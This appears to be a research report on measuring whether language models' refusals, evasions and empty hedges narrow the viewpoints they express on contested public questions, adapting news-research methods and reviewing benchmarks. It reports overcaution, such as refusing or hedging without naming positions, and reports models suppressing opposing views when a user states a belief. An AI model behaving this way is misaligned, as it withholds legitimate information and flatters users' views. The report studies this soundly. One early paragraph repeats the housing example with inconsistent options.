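# Measuring whether hedging and refusals by language models narrow the range of viewpoints they express

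## What narrowing means and what news research offers for measuring it

People use large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to learn about public questions. Informed people disagree about some of these questions, such as migration, taxation and the death penalty, and no further fact would settle them for everyone. When asked about them, the models often decline to answer, stress that the matter is complex, or answer in general terms. The companies that train the models have reasons for wanting this caution, including the wish to stay out of party politics, but it may mean that readers encounter fewer of the positions people actually hold. Scholars of news coverage have worked on a similar problem for more than fifty years, and much of their method can be applied to language models.

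### One question, four replies

Suppose people hold four positions on what a city should do about homes that owners rent to tourists by the night: ban these rentals, limit them to a set number of nights per year, tax them, or leave them alone. A user asks a model what the city should do.

Suppose people hold four positions on a housing question: a cap, a tax, a ban and doing nothing. If the model replies that it cannot help with political topics, the reader sees none of the four, but knows this and can look elsewhere. If it replies that housing is a complex issue on which reasonable people differ, the reader again sees none of them and learns only that people disagree, though the text looks like an answer. If it argues for a tax and gives reasons, the reader sees one position and may not realize there are others. A fuller reply might give an argument for each of the cap, the tax and doing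 nothing, but leave the reader unaware that anyone wants a ban.

A *position* is a distinct answer to a contested question that a person could hold. The list of four is a *reference range*, the positions a researcher compares a model's output against. The researcher needs to state its source and population, since party programmes and a survey of tenants would yield different lists. *Coverage* is the share of the reference range that a response, or a set of responses, expresses. The refusal and the "complex issue" reply have zero coverage, the argument for a tax has one quarter, and the fullest reply has three quarters. The missing ban is an *omission*, a position or fact in the reference range that a response leaves out without saying so.

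This report distinguishes four kinds of caution in replies. A *refusal* declines the request, whether through an error message, stock text or generated text. An *evasion* appears to comply but answers a different or weaker request, as when a user asks for a speech in favour of the ban on tourist lets and gets a neutral history of such lets. An *empty hedge* is cautious wording that names no position or argument, such as "this is a complex issue". A *substantive hedge* states a specific counterargument, uncertainty or rival position, for instance that a tax may do little where owners can pass it on to their guests. Counting cautious phrases would treat the two kinds of hedge alike, although a substantive hedge gives the reader more to consider.

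*Narrowing* is a shortfall in the positions expressed that follows a pattern and that no stated, evenly applied reason for caution explains. None of the four replies amounts to narrowing by itself. A single reply might omit the ban by chance or for lack of space. If ninety replies in a hundred name the other three positions but omit the ban, that is a pattern, and researchers must still check whether a stated rule explains it. A developer's rule against taking sides would explain why the model does not recommend a ban, but not why it fails to mention that some people want one. To check whether a model follows a rule evenly, researchers use *paired prompts*, two requests that have the same form but ask for opposite positions or concern counterpart subjects, such as a speech for the ban and a speech against it.

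### Content analysis

Content analysis turns text into counts using rules that another person could follow. The researcher chooses a body of text and a unit to count (an article, a paragraph, a single opinion), writes a codebook that defines the categories, and has two or more coders apply it independently. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, describe the two standards scholars use to judge the result. A coding is valid if it captures the concept the researcher intended and nothing else, and reliable if repeating the work gives the same findings, whoever does it. Methods that are strong on one standard are often weak on the other. Counting certain words is perfectly repeatable but may miss the meaning. A careful reading catches the meaning, but the results depend on the reader.

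A study of the *New York Times* shows how much labour can be involved. For *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist W. Lance Bennett collected all 2,148 items that the paper's index listed under "Nicaragua" from January 1983 to mid-October 1986. The Reagan administration and Congress were then fighting over money for the contras, the rebels at war with Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Two coders read the index's summary of each item and decided whether it contained an opinion on the policy, whose opinion it was, and whether it was for, against or divided. They found 1,177 opinions, with an intercoder reliability of .94, where 1 would be full agreement. Bennett deliberately kept the scheme simple by counting a statement by the president the same as one by a protest group.

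Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complains that coders often draw conclusions from totals of positive and negative messages without measuring how noticeable each message is to a reader. An opinion in the headline then counts the same as one in the last paragraph.

In studies of model output, responses replace articles and positions replace opinions. The coder is often a *judge model*, a language model that codes or scores other models' responses. Kunjar and colleagues give some reason for caution about relying on judge models. They tested language models on 3,314 news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States, and their manual coders consistently did better than the generative models of the time.

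### Four ideas from news research

*Agenda-setting* is the influence of the news on which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested it in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the campaign coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that reached the town. The emphasis each issue received in major coverage had a correlation of .97 with the emphasis voters gave it, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

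That figure is unusually high, and it rests on a handful of issue categories. In a later overview, McCombs puts the great majority of such comparisons at .50 or better. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) also criticizes the design for comparing one community with its media at one time. The paper notes that scholars disagreed about which way the influence ran; editors may follow their readers' worries.

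In model output, the counterpart of the news agenda is the space and order that a response gives to each topic. A researcher could ask a model many times what a city council should discuss about housing, rank the topics in its answers, and compare the ranking with a survey. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount in *Agenda-Setting Research* that the field later widened from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes. Attribute prominence is closer to the present problem. A reply may name three of four policies for tourist lets but give four paragraphs to the tax and half a sentence to each of the other two. Its coverage is three quarters, but most readers will remember the tax.

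*Framing* is how a text presents an issue once it has come up. Entman defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient. A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that a text makes prominent, such as cost, fairness or public safety. According to Entman, frames define a problem, diagnose its causes, make moral judgments and suggest remedies, though a text need not do all four. He borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When the same programme was described in terms of the 400 who would die, 22 percent did.

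What frames leave out may matter as much as what they include. Entman observes that in the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, the news offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions first and war probably later. Elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Readers therefore saw a real dispute, with facts and evaluations on both sides, but the range of options left out negotiation.

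A researcher who applies this to a model codes each function separately. The fullest reply about tourist lets might define the problem only as lost revenue for the city, and never as rising rents or as an owner's right to use a property. A coder who recorded only positions would miss this narrow definition of the problem.

Bennett uses the term *indexing* to describe how journalists tend to match the range of viewpoints in news and editorials to the range in mainstream government debate. Coders found 889 opinions in the news reports on Nicaragua, of which 604 came from United States government officials or institutions and 139 from domestic nongovernmental voices. Opinion polls came up 30 times in 1,860 news stories and reached the headlines five times, although opposition to the policy averaged almost 60 percent in the Harris poll. Over 17 periods, the newspaper's net editorial opposition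 correlated with congressional opposition at .63, and a second measure of editorial opposition correlated at .76.

The sharper test came in 1986, when the White House accused vulnerable members of the House of being soft on communism and the opposition in Congress collapsed. Critical voices from Congress fell to 5 percent of all opinion in the *Times*, from an average of 19 percent just before. Editorial opposition fell to the bottom of its earlier range, although in Bennett's view this was when an independent press had the most reason to speak up.

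This is suggestive, though Bennett admits that 17 periods are few. The measure is also circular, because Bennett took the level of congressional opposition from the news pages of the *Times*. The data therefore cannot fully show whether Congress fell silent or the newspaper stopped quoting it. For this reason, a reference range should come from a source outside the text being tested.

Later work has kept the idea but qualified it. Zaller and Chiu, in *Government's Little Helper*, found strong support for it in news coverage of foreign policy crises from 1946 on, but found that the press was more independent of Congress and the president after the Cold War. Sabry (2017), in *Unamerican Views*, argues that the model applies poorly outside the United States. Althaus and colleagues (1996), in *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, noted that the hypothesis has two readings with very different predictions.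 The proportional reading is that the news gives each view roughly the share it has among officials, while the parametric reading is that officials only set the outer limits. Measuring a language model's coverage of viewpoints involves the same ambiguity, since a model can mention every position and still give nearly all its words to one.

A researcher would test a model for indexing by comparing its output with a list of the positions that parties and legislators defend and a list of those that the public holds. The output is indexed in Bennett's sense if it matches the first list and omits the positions found only in the second. If the reference range comes from party programmes alone, a perfectly indexed model scores full coverage even though it omits views held only by the public.

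The last idea comes from *The Uncensored War* (1986), Daniel Hallin's book on the reporting of the Vietnam War. Hallin drew two circles, one inside the other, which the press scholar Jay Rosen explains in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). The inner circle is the *sphere of consensus*, where journalists feel no need to present opposing views. The *sphere of legitimate controversy* surrounds it, and there journalists aim for balance. The *sphere of deviance*, outside both circles, holds views that journalists leave out or present as unacceptable. The borders move, usually without announcement, and journalists often enforce them without realizing it.

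For a model, the corresponding measurement is how its responses treat each position. A coder records whether they assert it flatly, set it beside its rivals, condemn it, refuse to discuss it or never mention it. If the comparison with journalism holds, hedges should cluster on matters that the model treats as legitimate controversy, and refusals on those it treats as deviance. The results describe where the borders between the spheres are, not where they should be. The borders also depend on which public one has in mind. MediaSmarts' *The Hidden News* places the idea of a death penalty mostly in the sphere of deviance in Canada and in that of legitimate controversy in the United States, yet the same model answers users in both countries.

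### Where the analogy fails

A newspaper article is the same for all readers and stays in the archive, whereas a model generates text only on request, and the request shapes the text. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied six models ahead of the Swedish election of September 2026. They point out that any bias in such a system depends on, among other things, the user's request, the provider's policies, the issue, the direction the user asks for, the language and the date. If a user asks for arguments in favour of a ban, the resulting one-sided text should not count as narrowing.

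A language model therefore has no fixed body of output to sample. Bennett could take every item on Nicaragua, but someone who studies a model has to create the material by writing prompts, and an odd choice of prompts can produce a narrow range or a wide one. Bruinsma and colleagues dealt with this by using many prompts. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and with neutral, positive and negative wordings, which made 24,717 prompts for each model and 148,302 responses in all. The tasks came from IssueBench, a collection of writing templates derived from real users' requests. No model showed a clear preference for a party, and the responses varied with the issue and the task.

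The same prompt can also yield different replies. A model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of likely candidates, so a second run may include a position that the first left out. The Swedish figures work out to one response per prompt, which is a good way to average over wordings but cannot show how much the replies to any one prompt vary.

The explanations from news research apply to language models less well than the measurements do. Bennett explains indexing by the situation of journalists, who need a quick rule they can defend to managers and the public, but a model is not in that situation. If a model's output tracks parliamentary debate, the cause may be the text it was first trained on, a later stage of training or a safety policy. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading an ideology into such patterns.

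### Three ranges to measure

Because a model's replies vary and depend on what users request, "the range a model expresses" can mean three things. The range within one response is the set of viewpoints a single reader sees. The range across repeated responses to the same question is the set that many readers see between them. The *range on request* is the set of positions a model will argue for when a user asks for each one. These ranges can differ widely, as they do for three invented models given the question about tourist lets.

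| Behaviour of the invented model | Within one response | Across 100 responses | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a single position, which varies at random from reply to reply | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Always describes the cap, the tax and leaving lets alone | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Always gives an empty hedge, but will write speeches for the cap and the tax | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

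Users of the model that argues for one position at random would together see the whole debate, but each of them might think the matter settled. The model that always describes the same three policies will describe the ban to anyone who asks about it, but that is little help to a reader who has never heard of it. The range of views a model will express on request also depends on the kind of text requested. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a model may refuse to write a persuasive social-media post but agree to write a policy memo on the same issue.

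Coverage of viewpoints within one response comes closest to what a user experiences, but a short response cannot include every viewpoint. A low coverage score for one response is weak evidence of narrowing unless the same viewpoints are also missing across many responses.

### From text to readers

All three are measurements of text. McCombs and Shaw also interviewed people, and those interviews were half of their evidence. Entman cautions that a frame researchers detect in a text may not influence its audience, because what people notice depends on the ideas they already hold. Finding that a model's output is narrow therefore doesn't show that anyone's beliefs have narrowed.

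Experiments are needed to show how text affects its readers. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early one by Maurice Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that was slanted for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without it to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

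Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 participants in all. Participants wrote about public issues while an assistant offered slanted suggestions for completing their sentences. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, on issues such as the death penalty and felons' voting rights. Most participants were unaware of the slant, as the researchers had already reported in a 2024 preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*,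 warning participants before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

These experiments deliberately slanted the model's text towards one side and showed it to people as they typed. They did not test refusals or hedges. The results make it plausible that a model's text can change minds without anyone noticing, but they don't show whether omitting a position has any effect. To test this, researchers could give one group replies that name all four policies for tourist lets, give another group the same replies with the ban left out, and then ask both groups what a city could do.

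## Choosing the issues and listing the positions to look for

A researcher can check whether a model leaves out a ban on tourist lets only if they know that some people want one. A reply that describes a cap, a tax and leaving lets alone covers every position on a list that lacks the ban, but only three of five on a list that includes both a citywide ban and a ban in the old town only. A claim of narrowing therefore means little until the researcher states the reference range, which is the list of positions they looked for.

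Without a list of positions to look for, a researcher can still count how many different positions a model expresses, but the count can mislead. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models represent disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that a low count may be appropriate if the population largely agrees on one view. A high count may include views that nobody in the population holds.

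### Why "both sides" is too short a list

The easiest list of positions to write has two entries, for and against. If the question is whether a city should ban tourist lets, everyone who prefers a cap, a tax or no rule at all counts as an opponent. A model could then cover every position on the list without mentioning a cap or a tax.

Listing two positions is enough for a yes-or-no referendum, but ready-made lists often reduce other questions to two positions as well. *MillStone* (2025), a test of how open-minded models are, took its issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica site that summarizes 107 contentious debates in American society. The site supplied 517 arguments for and 498 against, an average of more than nine per issue, but only two positions on each. Some of its questions also favored one side, such as "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" The researchers had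 a model rephrase them neutrally, and the positions became that a vegetarian diet is beneficial and that it is not. Neither position fits someone who thinks the diet is good for the climate but risky for small children.

Baden and Springer (2017), in *Conceptualizing viewpoint diversity in news discourse*, find the same weakness in studies of journalism. Many code whether a text supports the official line or leans left or right, and treat disagreement as evidence of diverse viewpoints. But people can disagree about a policy while understanding the issue in the same way, or support the same policy for unrelated reasons.

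### Different conclusions and different reasons

Baden and Springer tell such cases apart by the standard a text uses to judge something good or bad. They adapt seven standards from the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot. The table applies them to the ban on tourist lets, using invented reasons.

| Standard | What counts as good | A reason for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Inspired | What is true, divine or amazing | The old town is too beautiful to become a hotel |
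| Popular | What people want | Most residents want the lets gone |
| Moral | What is social and fair | Families should not lose homes to visitors |
| Civic | What people have agreed or decided | The buildings have permits as homes |
| Economic | What is profitable | Permanent residents support shops all year |
| Functional | What works | A ban is easier to enforce than a limit on nights |
| Ecological | What is sustainable | Short stays mean more laundry and more flights |

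A reply that defends the ban because it would raise shop takings, wages and tax receipts gives three reasons, all of them economic. Baden and Springer would count these as variations on one interpretation. In their own example, accounts of a factory's closure may blame consumer, labour or financial markets, but all of them explain the closure by markets.

*Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), a review of language-processing research, similarly distinguishes between opinions, which describe what people think, and arguments, which explain why. A researcher can apply this distinction by listing the positions on an issue and, under each position, the reasons for holding it. A model that names all four policies but defends each only by its effect on the city budget would then have full coverage of positions but poor coverage of reasons.

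Baden and Springer acknowledge weaknesses in the scheme. It identifies ways of seeing an issue from repeated patterns, so it may miss an important argument that appears only once. It also favours extreme views, because unusual assumptions stand out, and it does not assess which contributions are worth having.

### Sorting the issues

Before collecting any data, the researcher should sort the issues into settled facts, open value disputes, and questions that mix the two. A question concerns a *settled fact* if evidence can answer it and qualified experts overwhelmingly agree on the answer. They agree, for example, that vaccines do not cause autism. The reference range for such a question has only one entry, because counting denial of the fact as a missing position would reward false balance. An *open value dispute*, such as whether a state may ever execute a murderer, remains even among people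 who accept the same facts.

Most policy questions are *mixed*, meaning that only part of the question is factual. For example, evidence can help establish how much tourist lets raise rents, but not how to weigh tenants' interests against owners'. The researcher can split such a question, note what the evidence supports on the factual part, and list a range of positions on the rest.

A question that looks factual can still be open. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, the open database that supplies data to Wikipedia. More than one answer can be legitimate, depending on which sources and authorities a person recognizes. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the dispute. If a researcher had classified these claims as settled fact, the models' unqualified answers would have looked correct. The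 claims belong with the mixed questions, because choosing an authority is partly a matter of values.

Researchers should sort the issues into settled and open before they see the model's answers. A researcher who has already seen a model omit a position may be tempted to call the issue settled to excuse the omission, or to call it open if the aim is to show bias. Two people should sort the issues independently by a written rule and report where they differ. Researchers should also choose the issues by a rule, such as taking every policy question from one national survey. Otherwise they may pick the topics on which the model is already known to be cautious, and learn little about the rest.

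### Surveys and party positions

After choosing the issues, the researcher needs a source for the positions, and each source represents some people's views better than others'. Baden and Springer describe four standards from democratic theory for whose views the news should include. The *representative liberal* standard requires the views of elected politicians, in proportion, and the *participatory liberal* standard adds those of people outside the elite. The *discursive* standard requires every relevant interpretation, whoever voices it, so that people can test the interpretations against each other. The *constructionist* standard requires both many speakers and many interpretations, especially those that challenge the mainstream. Party programmes may meet the first standard but fail the other three.

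Opinion surveys suit the participatory standard. A good survey names its population and estimates how many people hold each view, so the researcher can see whether a position the model omits is held by 2 percent of people or by 40 percent. But respondents can choose only from the answers they are offered. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini as a voting adviser for the 2025 German election, used a survey question that asked respondents to place themselves on a numbered scale between lower taxes and more social services. Someone who wants higher taxes to pay off public debt has no place on that scale. An open question such as "What should the city do about tourist lets?" avoids this problem, though someone must then code the answers. Wu and Bodhwani advise checking a survey's sampling, question wording, dates and weighting.

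Party programmes are public and dated, so anyone can check them. Voting advice applications, websites that match voters to parties or candidates by their answers to a policy questionnaire, make parties easier to compare because they all respond to the same statements. As the previous section explained, however, a list drawn only from parties cannot reveal that a model ignores views found only among the public. The questionnaire narrows the list further, since the parties' views on tourist lets, for example, will not appear if no statement mentions them. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that the questionnaire's designers decide which dimensions of political disagreement count, and describes research on the Swiss site Smartvote in which seemingly small design choices substantially changed the site's recommendations.

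### Debate sites

On the debate website Kialo, users post short arguments for and against a claim and moderators keep them organized, which saves researchers much of the work of separating one argument from another. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 Kialo topics with 762 opinions, 373 for and 389 against. Each topic has between 4 and 18 opinions.

Kialo's entries average only 14 words and don't read like ordinary discussion, so the researchers added material from Reddit. They collected up to 2,000 comments per topic and found the five closest in meaning to each Kialo opinion. OpenAI's GPT-4o then expanded the opinion in the style of each comment. This produced 3,810 passages of about 100 words, each with a known source opinion. Human raters rated 100 of them for fidelity to the original, giving an average of 4.92 out of 5. The Reddit comments scored only 3.31 for relevance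 to the topic.

A researcher can use PERSPECTRA to test whether coders or judge models recognize an opinion in unfamiliar wording, because the source of each passage is known. In a test that bears directly on how long a reference range should be, Nie and colleagues joined several passages into a paragraph and asked how many distinct opinions it contained. People gave the exact number 44 percent of the time and were off by about one on average. The best of 12 models, most of them small and none recent, gave the exact number 36.2 percent of the time. On the paragraphs that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5 percent of their answers were too high, possibly because they mistook new wording for a new opinion.

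The human figure is more worrying for this purpose. If people cannot reliably count the opinions in a text built from known opinions, the length of any list of positions is partly a convention. Covering five positions out of ten may then differ from covering five out of eight only in how finely someone split the list.

Researchers need a list of positions, but debate sites also tend to list reasons. Under the claim that trophy hunting should be illegal, PERSPECTRA has one opinion that hunting helps conservation and another that it benefits local communities. Both opinions support the same position, so a topic with 18 opinions may have only two positions. Some topics are matters of taste, such as whether the Marvel universe is better than the DC universe, and a study of public questions should drop them.

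### Crowd discussions and PluralEval

Ordinary online discussion comes closer to what people think when nobody has given them options. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, use it in a procedure called PluralEval. Their data set, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 Reddit threads from AskPolitics, AskEconomics and AITA, a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The procedure runs as follows:

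1. Collect the free-form comments that people wrote in reply to a question.
2. Split each comment into atomic opinions, which make one claim each. "Tax them, because the city needs the money" becomes a call for a tax and a claim about the budget.
3. Merge the opinions that express the same view, and summarize each group. The summaries form the reference range.
4. Ask a model for a set number of opinions on the question, such as ten, in a single reply.
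5. Have a judge model decide which of the summaries the reply expresses.

Coverage is the share of summaries expressed. Mundada and colleagues found that it fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, and that the models suppressed opposing views. They tested this only on threads with enough contradictory opinions for suppression to be detectable. A stated belief also made the models worse at judging what the crowd preferred. In one check on AITA, GPT-4.1 had to say which of two groups of opinions had more votes. Mundada and colleagues report that it was right 77.4 percent of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent when the prompt contained a belief.

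This finding is serious for users because people who mention their own view may be the ones who most need to hear another. But it does not show what models do on their own, because in step 4 they are asked for a list of opinions.

The judge model probably makes the coverage scores too high. It agreed with human raters on 80 percent of 100 pairs, and most of the disagreements arose because it matched opinions that were on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is lenient with every model. That would be true if all models wrote with equal precision, but a lenient judge is likely to raise scores most for models that write vaguely, and vagueness is part of what a study of hedging should detect.

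The merging step is also hard to check. Human annotators preferred PluralEval's groups to those of a rival method 65.5 percent of the time, which shows an improvement but not that the groups are distinct. A small minority's view can easily be merged into a larger, similar one. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups the people instead of their statements.

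Positions collected from crowds also have gaps. A peer reviewer of PluralEval objected that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a study of political and social forums on Reddit, found that people who believed their opinion was in the minority stayed silent 72.6 percent of the time, and that their opinions were half as likely to appear as those of the majority. A reference range drawn from such threads may therefore lack the positions that a model is most likely to omit.

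Recent threads may also contain text that models wrote. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, avoided this by using book reviews collected no later than 2017. For each book, they built the reference from 1,000 human reviews and set aside 500 others to compare with reviews by models. Some models came close to the full breadth of what reviewers discussed, but rarer perspectives remained underrepresented. Held-out human text is useful with any of these methods, because a new sample of people will also miss part of the range, and a model's shortfall means more if it is larger than theirs. An early cut-off is less suitable for public questions, since a list from 2017 would miss every proposal made after that.

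### Expert literature

Textbooks and scholarly reviews contain positions with few supporters but careful arguments, which a survey or a forum may miss. These sources suit the discursive standard and help with the factual part of a mixed question. However, they may omit views that many people hold but no scholar defends, and new proposals may take years to enter a textbook.

*Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) describes a benchmark of perspectives drawn from OpenStax, a series of openly licensed textbooks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was used to build it, and three annotators with graduate training in machine learning and language processing checked a sample. Using a model saves labour, but if the model overlooked a perspective in a chapter, the benchmark may omit it. A specialist in the chapter's subject would be more likely than these annotators to notice the omission.

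### Agreement among models

The easiest method needs no human source. The researcher puts the same question to many models, treats whatever most of them mention as the reference range, and looks for models that omit part of it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of agreement to find omissions in descriptions of political figures. The method works well when one model leaves out what the others include.

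A list compiled from the models' own answers cannot reveal a position that all the models omit. Suppose ten models describe the cap, the tax and leaving lets alone, and none mentions the ban. The list then has three entries, and every model scores full coverage. Adding an eleventh model helps only if that model mentions the ban.

Models tend to make similar errors on questions whose answers researchers can check. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of .77, compared with a typical .1 to .3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly,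 they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

All of this evidence concerns questions with a correct answer, and it may not fully apply to open-ended text about contested issues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent claim that models write strikingly similar open-ended replies. It found that much of the similarity was what any answers to the same prompt would share, although some remained after accounting for this. How often models omit the same positions on public questions is therefore uncertain, and measuring it requires a method that can detect these shared omissions.

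Models can still help to draft a list. In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. This suggests collecting every position that any model mentions, rather than only those that most models mention. The researcher then has to find people who hold each position before adding it to the reference range.

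### Recording whose range it is

Every source of positions has gaps, so a sound approach is to build the list from at least two and record where each position came from. If a ban appears in both a residents' survey and party programmes, the finding that a model omits it does not depend on one source.

The record should include the country, language, date and population, and how common a view must be to be listed. For tourist lets, the population might be adult residents of the city, surveyed with open questions in the local language in May 2026, and the list might include every policy that at least 1 percent of respondents proposed. With 1,000 respondents, that threshold is ten people, so the rarest entries are uncertain. Wu and Bodhwani warn that very small groups give too few answers to support an estimate, but also that a national total can hide large differences between groups. For example,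 a list for the whole country might lack a position that is common in the tourist districts.

Language needs its own entry because speakers of different languages in one country may disagree about what the options are, and a translated list imposes one group's options on the other. The date matters because a model without web search cannot describe a proposal that first appeared after its training data ended, so the omission is not evidence of caution.

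The researcher should settle on the list before running the prompts, but some replies will contain positions that nobody foresaw. If people turn out to hold one of these positions, the researcher can add it in a new, dated version of the list and rescore every model.

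## Writing the prompts and sampling the responses

The wording of a prompt limits what a researcher can learn by comparing the replies with the reference range. If the prompt is "Should the city ban tourist lets?", nearly every reply will mention a ban, even if the model would not have raised it unasked. With an open question such as "What should the city do about tourist lets?", the researcher can see whether the model omits the ban.

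### Four kinds of prompt

| Prompt | Example | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | What should the city do about tourist lets? | Which positions a reader meets without naming any | Whether the model would argue for the others if asked |
| Writing task with neutral wording | Write a blog post about tourist lets | Whether the model takes a side by default | Whether a one-sided text reflects the model or the genre |
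| Request for one position | Write a speech for a ban on tourist lets | Whether that position belongs to the range on request | What users see if they don't ask for it |
| Forced-choice item | The city should ban tourist lets: agree or disagree? | A score that is easy to compare across models | Hedges, omissions and any position not on offer |

Open questions are the most direct test of whether a model narrows the range of viewpoints it expresses. Neutral writing tasks matter because people often use models to write, and other people may then read the result. A set of prompts that each request a single position needs its own scoring method, described in a later section.

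### Why questionnaire results transfer poorly

Early studies of models' politics relied heavily on questionnaires, especially the Political Compass Test. This online test presents 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

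Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models without that pressure. Even the most compliant model failed to choose an answer about a quarter of the time, and four models never chose one. Of the 100 invalid responses the researchers read, 63 percent argued for both sides, 22 percent argued for one side and only 6 percent were refusals. A researcher studying hedging would want to keep these responses, which a forced-choice prompt is designed to prevent.

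Small changes in wording also changed GPT-3.5's answers. It agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to express a clear opinion in a longer text, such as a blog post. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in the longer text. No proposition showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that the models tended to agree with whatever the questionnaire stated.

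The two formats still give different results with newer models. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared multiple-choice and free-text answers from seven of these models. The answers fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6 percent of matched cases.

There is still a case for questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons, and cites research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on different tests. It also concedes that fixed choices miss much of what a model would express in open text. Agreement between questionnaires is some evidence that they measure something stable, but it doesn't show whether the same lean would appear in an essay. Questionnaire scores also can't show which views a written reply left out, such as the ban in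 a reply about tourist lets.

### IssueBench

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026), in *IssueBench*, built a test from requests that people had actually made. They started with 1.77 million opening messages to chatbots, from five collections of conversations. After removing messages that were not in English or clearly irrelevant, they used GPT-4 to find about 32,100 that concerned politics. From these they made the prompts as follows:

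1. Software grouped similar messages into 396 clusters. The researchers discarded spam and other unsuitable clusters and drew one issue from each of the remaining 212, such as "the legalization of marijuana".
2. They wrote three framings of each issue: a neutral one, a positive one that adds a phrase such as "being a good idea", and a negative one that adds "being a bad idea".
3. GPT-4 picked out about 8,700 messages that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the issue in each message with a blank and removed any words that favoured a side. They kept the rest, including misspellings such as "write me a poeem about". This produced 3,916 distinct templates.
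4. Combining every issue, framing and template gave 2,490,576 prompts.

The experiments tested ten models on 1,000 of the templates. A judge model gave each reply one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or refusal. "Mostly" means the reply favours one side but briefly mentions the other.

Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its replies get the same label. With neutral prompts, every model had a clear tendency on at least 70 percent of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of these it leaned for or against. Few people would object to some of these leanings, such as the one against domestic violence, but the model also consistently favoured gender-inclusive language, which divides Americans. On 20 issues, the researchers compared the models with visitors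 to the voting website iSideWith. All the models were much closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones, though the visitors chose to take part and may not be typical of either party's voters.

The models usually took a side when told to, but often also mentioned the other side. GPT-4o-mini did this consistently on 77 positively framed issues and 86 negatively framed ones. Röttger and colleagues call this a subtle distortion, because the user didn't ask for the other view. But it may widen the range of views a reader sees.

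The ten models were also very similar. Every pair differed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 (identical patterns of labels) to 1 (completely different patterns). The models differed most on two issues in Chinese politics, where the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were less critical of China than the others. Someone who switches between these models for a second opinion may therefore see much the same leanings.

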